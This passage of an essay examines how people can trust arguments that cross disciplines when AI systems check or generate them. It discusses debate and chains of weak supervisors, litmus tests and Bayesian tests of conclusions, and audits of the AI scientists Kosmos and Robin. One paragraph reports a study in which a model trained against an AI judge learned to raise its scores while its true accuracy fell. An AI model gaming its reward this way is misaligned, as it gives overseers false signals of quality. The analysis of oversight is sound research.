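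People need to trust an AI checker much less when it reports a fault than when it reports none. If the fault is that the chemist measured the total amount of a substance and the toxicologist meant only the dissolved form, someone can ask the two specialists. The 45 scientists could tell whether AI criticisms were right even when no human reviewer had thought of them. But when a checker reports no faults, people have nothing specific to examine and have to rely on its ability to find faults.

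Proof assistants largely avoid this difficulty because the part that does the checking is small enough for people to study, while other AI checkers are far too large for that. One alternative is a chain in which people supervise a fairly weak system, which supervises a stronger one, and so on. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a study of such chains by Engels and colleagues, who used four games to represent supervision. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. If each link in a chain of five works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 59% of the time.

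Another reason for trust is that, in the theory of debate, honesty is the winning strategy, but only under certain conditions. In a reply to comments on the 2025 version, Irving said the guarantee requires the two systems to be similar, because a much stronger or very different prover could hide flaws that the estimator cannot detect. That requirement conflicts with the best defence against correlated errors, which is to use systems that differ. If both debaters have the same blind spot, neither will point out the fault to the judge.

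Training can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using an AI judge's scores as the reward. The scores kept rising, but the model's true accuracy peaked early and then fell, because it was learning to get high scores rather than correct answers. Training by debate reduced this problem. The researchers could detect the drop in accuracy only because they had the correct answers, which they would not have for arguments that nobody can check.

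The remaining evidence is the checker's record on faults that people already know about. Someone could plant errors in sound arguments, including errors where one discipline relies on another, and count how many the checker finds. If it found all of 300 planted errors, its true miss rate for errors of that kind would very probably be below 1%. The result would be much weaker evidence about errors that nobody thought to plant. For example, a test for drug trials designed before March 2006 might well have left out a difference between the immune cells of monkeys and humans.

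## Can the conclusion be tested without following the argument?

The checks described so far, by people or by AI systems, all examine an argument's steps. Sometimes people can test the conclusion directly instead. For example, researchers could give fish oil capsules to patients with Raynaud's phenomenon and observe the effect, without having to settle every step of the argument linking the two.

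### Success that an outsider can recognise

Nguyen uses the term *litmus test* for a success that people without expertise can recognise. Anyone can test a self-proclaimed expert axe-thrower by asking them to hit a target. Outsiders can't judge what an aeronautical engineer says about a wing, but they can see that planes rarely crash. This gives them a reason to trust the field as a whole, then its licences and peer review, and through those the individual engineer.

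Outsiders have no such test for other fields. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, admits that he cannot tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. (Proof assistants have since made this easier, because anyone with a suitable computer can run the check.) Particle physics is just as obscure to him, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Trust in a field that people can test extends to the fields it relies on, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls *indirect calibration*.

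Distrust can spread in the same way. Nguyen imagines a field called Jungian macroeconomics, with its own university departments and a journal. An outsider could not judge any of its claims, but might notice that the fields drawing on it had all started to fail their own litmus tests.

A field is a *cognitive island* if it has neither a litmus test nor a link to a field that has one, so that only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. Many practical arguments are partly moral. For example, whether a town should close a well depends on how much risk is acceptable, which can't be determined by measuring the water.

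Litmus tests can help a town council choose a good chemist and a good toxicologist, but they do not show that the two experts' results fit together. Nguyen accepts this, saying that even someone who had identified the true experts with complete precision could miss defeaters when applying their arguments to new situations. The council in the water case had already found good experts, but it would have had to test the conclusion to learn whether their combined argument worked.

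### Which field deserves the blame?

Millgram objects that most activities draw on many fields, so when something goes wrong, it may not be obvious which field the error came from. He compares this to the Duhem–Quine thesis in the philosophy of science, which holds that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is false but not which one.

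Learning that a conclusion is false does little to identify which step of the argument failed. In the nine-step argument from earlier, each step had an independent 95% chance of holding, so the chance that at least one would fail was 37%. If the conclusion turns out to be false, at least one step did fail, but the chance that any particular step failed is only about 0.05/0.37, or 14%. Each specialist can still reasonably say that their own part is probably fine. Anyone could recognise that the Mars Climate Orbiter had been lost, but it took an investigation to trace the loss to a unit of measurement.

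Credit for a success is just as hard to assign, since outsiders rarely know which parts of physics a working reactor provides evidence for. Millgram asks what anyone can learn about string theory from such a reactor.

Nguyen claims only that indirect calibration gives outsiders *some* reason to trust a field, which is better than accepting its authority without thinking. Millgram's objection doesn't refute that claim, but it does show that this reason is too weak to certify a particular result for a new use.

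Millgram's alternative is the inspection mentioned earlier, in which people respond to similar trouble in several fields by examining the nearest field they all depend on. He calls the goal *refractive equilibrium*. "Equilibrium" means that no field's practitioners think they would do better to change which other fields they rely on. "Refractive" refers to how results change as they pass from one field to another, as light bends when it enters water. If the fields are out of equilibrium, people should investigate, and might change a field's methods or the rules for passing on its results.

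Suppose there is a 5% chance that a field has a serious fault. A field that relies on it has a 60% chance of running into trouble if the fault exists and a 10% chance otherwise. Trouble in one such field raises the probability of the fault to 24%. Trouble in three raises it to 92%, if the fields' other problems are independent, but they might not be. Pharmacology, nutrition and geology all use chemistry, but they also use statistics, so trouble in all three could come from a fault in either.

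The method also depends on researchers noticing when their field is in trouble. Researchers in different fields can be satisfied with one another's work and still be wrong, particularly if the users of a result cannot judge it. The pattern also takes years to appear. An argument that an AI system wrote yesterday may connect two fields in a way that nobody has tried, in which case there are no other users to look at.

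### When does a successful test support an argument?

How much a correct prediction supports an argument depends on how likely the prediction was to come true anyway. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if sound) / P(result if unsound).

The table starts from even odds that the argument is sound.

| Chance that the prediction comes true if the argument is sound | Chance if it is unsound | Odds that it is sound after a success | Odds after a failure |
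|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| 90% | 80% | 9 to 8 | 1 to 2 |

The first prediction is a good test, but the second is a poor one because a success would raise the probability that the argument is sound only from 50% to 53%. A failure would lower it to 33%. Supporting an argument therefore requires a prediction that would be unlikely to come true if the argument were unsound.

A bad argument can also reach a true conclusion. Suppose the water in a second town's well contains 30 micrograms per litre of the compound, of which 11 are dissolved. The town hall again compares the total, rather than the dissolved amount, with the threshold of 10 and concludes that the water is harmful. The conclusion is true, and a direct test of the water would confirm it. That is enough for people who care only about this well. But if the town hall takes the result as evidence that its method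 works, it will use the method on the next well, where the total is 12 and only 4 are dissolved, and wrongly conclude that the water is harmful.

The hardest figure to estimate is usually the chance that the prediction would come true even if the argument were unsound. In some kinds of research, people can approximate it by replacing the argument's key component with a random one and counting how often the random one does just as well.

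### Kosmos against random genes

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) used this approach to audit three hypotheses that the AI scientist Kosmos had generated about radiation. Experts had upheld Kosmos's interpretations only 58% of the time.

The first hypothesis was that the activity of a cell's DNA repair genes before irradiation predicted how strongly the cell would respond afterwards through p53, a gene that helps control the response to DNA damage. The second was that the activity of two genes, OGT and CDO1, predicted how much radiation would lower or raise the activity of certain groups of other genes in breast cancer cells. The third was that the activity of 12 genes in a prostate tumour predicted how soon signs of the cancer would return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment.

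The auditors recalculated each result, then repeated the calculation with thousands of randomly chosen genes or sets of genes. They did not have to judge Kosmos's biological reasoning, which they warn can sound convincing when the evidence is weak.

| Claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA repair genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
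| OGT predicts how strongly one group of genes is turned down | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts how strongly another group of genes is turned up | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
| Twelve genes predict recurrence | 248 patients | Concordance index of 0.613 | 1.66% |

The concordance index is the share of patient pairs that a score puts in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5. The 12 genes beat nearly all the random sets on that measure, but 37% of random sets did at least as well on another, the size of the difference in risk. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore called this result ambiguous. They counted CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, OGT as a failure and the DNA repair hypothesis as false.

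Calling the DNA repair hypothesis false is too strong. With only four cell lines, even a perfect correlation in either direction would occur by chance one time in 12, so these data could hardly have supported the hypothesis either.

The verdict on CDO1 is also too strong. The 0.39% means that 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well. If Kosmos picked CDO1 because it stood out in these data, it was bound to beat most random genes in the same data. In terms of Bayes' rule, the chance of this result without a real effect could be far higher than 0.39%. The same problem affects the 12 genes. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos and that new data or an experiment would be better. CDO1 is a promising lead until someone tests it in one of those ways.

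The random genes were still useful. Many random sets had an effect as large as that of the 12 genes, which makes the p = 0.007 from a standard test of those 12 less impressive than it looks. The audit was much better at exposing weak claims than at confirming strong ones.

### A glaucoma drug for another eye disease

An experiment can produce new data. The nonprofit FutureHouse ran one to test a hypothesis from Robin, an AI system that shared some developers with Kosmos. The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

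*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms of the disease. In the one it ranked highest, a layer of cells behind the retina becomes worse at swallowing debris from the light-sensitive cells. The system then drew on about 400 papers to suggest 30 existing drugs that might help. The argument combined cell biology, pharmacology and ophthalmology. Ghareeb has called Robin "a cross-disciplinary expert in drug discovery".

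The researchers first tested five of the top suggestions on retinal cells in the laboratory. One that worked was Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. After Robin processed the results, it suggested more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japanese doctors already use as an eye drop for glaucoma.

Ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold in a human analysis of the same experiment. Both analyses found an increase, but the difference in size matters to anyone deciding whether to pursue the drug. Whoever does the analysis must decide which cells to count, and Ghareeb and colleagues say that human scientists also differ on this. A laboratory result like this is not a litmus test in Nguyen's sense, because an outsider could not tell which figure to believe.

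The experiment also tested only the first part of the argument. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. So the result shows only that treated cells swallow more beads. Concluding that the drug would help patients also requires evidence that treated cells clear more of the real debris and that clearing it slows the loss of sight.

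The success was not very surprising, either. Robin had found a paper showing that Y-27632 helped such cells from human donors to swallow more. *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity* (2021) had also reported restoring this ability in retinal cells that lacked an important receptor. Once Y-27632 had worked again, another drug that blocks the same enzyme was likely to work too, whether or not either drug would help a patient. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what ripasudil does to cells in a dish but weak evidence that it treats the disease.

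The paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. FutureHouse says the published version now includes tests on cells taken from people and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm and has never been used in humans (update to Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, 2025). At the same time, *Nature* published a paper on Google's Co-Scientist, which had proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia. Some of them showed promise in cancer cell lines. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that both teams consider further preclinical and clinical tests necessary. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests a suitably narrow description of such a success, namely that the system generated candidates that received laboratory support under expert guidance. Co-Scientist received substantial guidance,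 with experts deciding which experiments to prioritise (*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

### Was the idea new?

FutureHouse said that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, but critics pointed to earlier research on ROCK inhibitors and macular degeneration. *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases* (Yamaguchi, Nakao and colleagues, 2017) proposed the enzyme ROCK as a target in macular degeneration, though most of its evidence concerned the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. It also noted that ripasudil eye drops reach the retina in rabbits. *Thrombospondin 1 Mediates Autophagy Upon Inhibition of the Rho-Associated Protein Kinase Inhibitor*, from November 2024, is a closer precedent. It reported that the same kind of retinal cell broke down more of its own waste when treated with a ROCK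 inhibitor, and it named ROCK as a possible target in macular degeneration, without specifying the dry form.

In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran quotes the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who thought anyone in the field would have recognised this as a meaningful hypothesis. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, welcomed complaints that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because they meant people believed it. FutureHouse maintained that, to its knowledge, no one had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form.

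That narrow claim seems to hold, but the broader idea had nearly been stated already. Experts often disagree about such cases. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) notes that even experts find it hard to judge whether a whole proposal is novel, and proposes checking the proposal's individual claims instead.

Patients have no reason to care who thought of a drug first, but novelty matters more to people judging how well an AI system combines fields. If specialists had already made most of the connections, a successful experiment is weaker evidence that the system's next combination will hold.

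### When no test comes in time

Some conclusions concern a decision that nobody can repeat. The jury in Sally Clark's trial had to decide whether she had killed her sons, and no later event would show whether it was right. People can still test a method on similar cases whose answers they know, but they need a reason to think the cases are similar enough.

Other conclusions take too long to test. The simplest way to check the claim that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035 was to wait until then. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, observe that validating a hypothesis from an AI system can take decades. They avoided the wait by asking Co-Scientist a question about bacteria whose answer a laboratory had spent years finding but had not yet published. The system proposed the same mechanism, though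 it had access to a 2023 paper by the team that contained part of the answer. A test like this is quick because people have already done the slow research, so it can show how good a system is but cannot confirm the system's next hypothesis.

Researchers can also measure something that changes sooner than the outcome people care about, such as bead uptake instead of eyesight. But this adds a step to the argument, because somebody also has to check that the earlier measurement predicts the outcome.

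A conclusion is hardest to test when the argument for it is meant to prevent harm. If the council closes the well, nobody will fall ill from its water, whether or not the argument for closing it was sound. By Bayes' rule, the absence of illness therefore does not change the odds that the argument was sound. The council could learn more from towns with similar water that kept their wells open, if there are any.

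Rare disasters are also hard to rule out from a safety record. If something has happened n times without an accident, and the occasions are independent, one can say only with 95% confidence that the risk each time is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk is below one in a million per flight would take about three million safe flights. The Nimrod had flown for 30 years, and for about 17 of them it had both the hot duct and the permanent refuelling equipment. Until the day it exploded, it would have passed a test based only on whether it stayed in the air.

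Sometimes testing a conclusion causes harm. The 2006 trial of the drug TGN1412 showed that the monkey results did not apply to humans, but it caused organ failure in six men. The men fell ill within hours, so the researchers could have learned the same thing and spared five of them by treating one man and waiting a day.

Comparing the two species' immune cells in a laboratory would have been better still, because it would have tested the step from one species to the other. A single step can often be tested when testing the conclusion is too slow or too dangerous. In the water case, this would only mean filtering a sample and measuring it again. But someone first has to notice that the argument depends on that step, and testing the conclusion was supposed to make that unnecessary.
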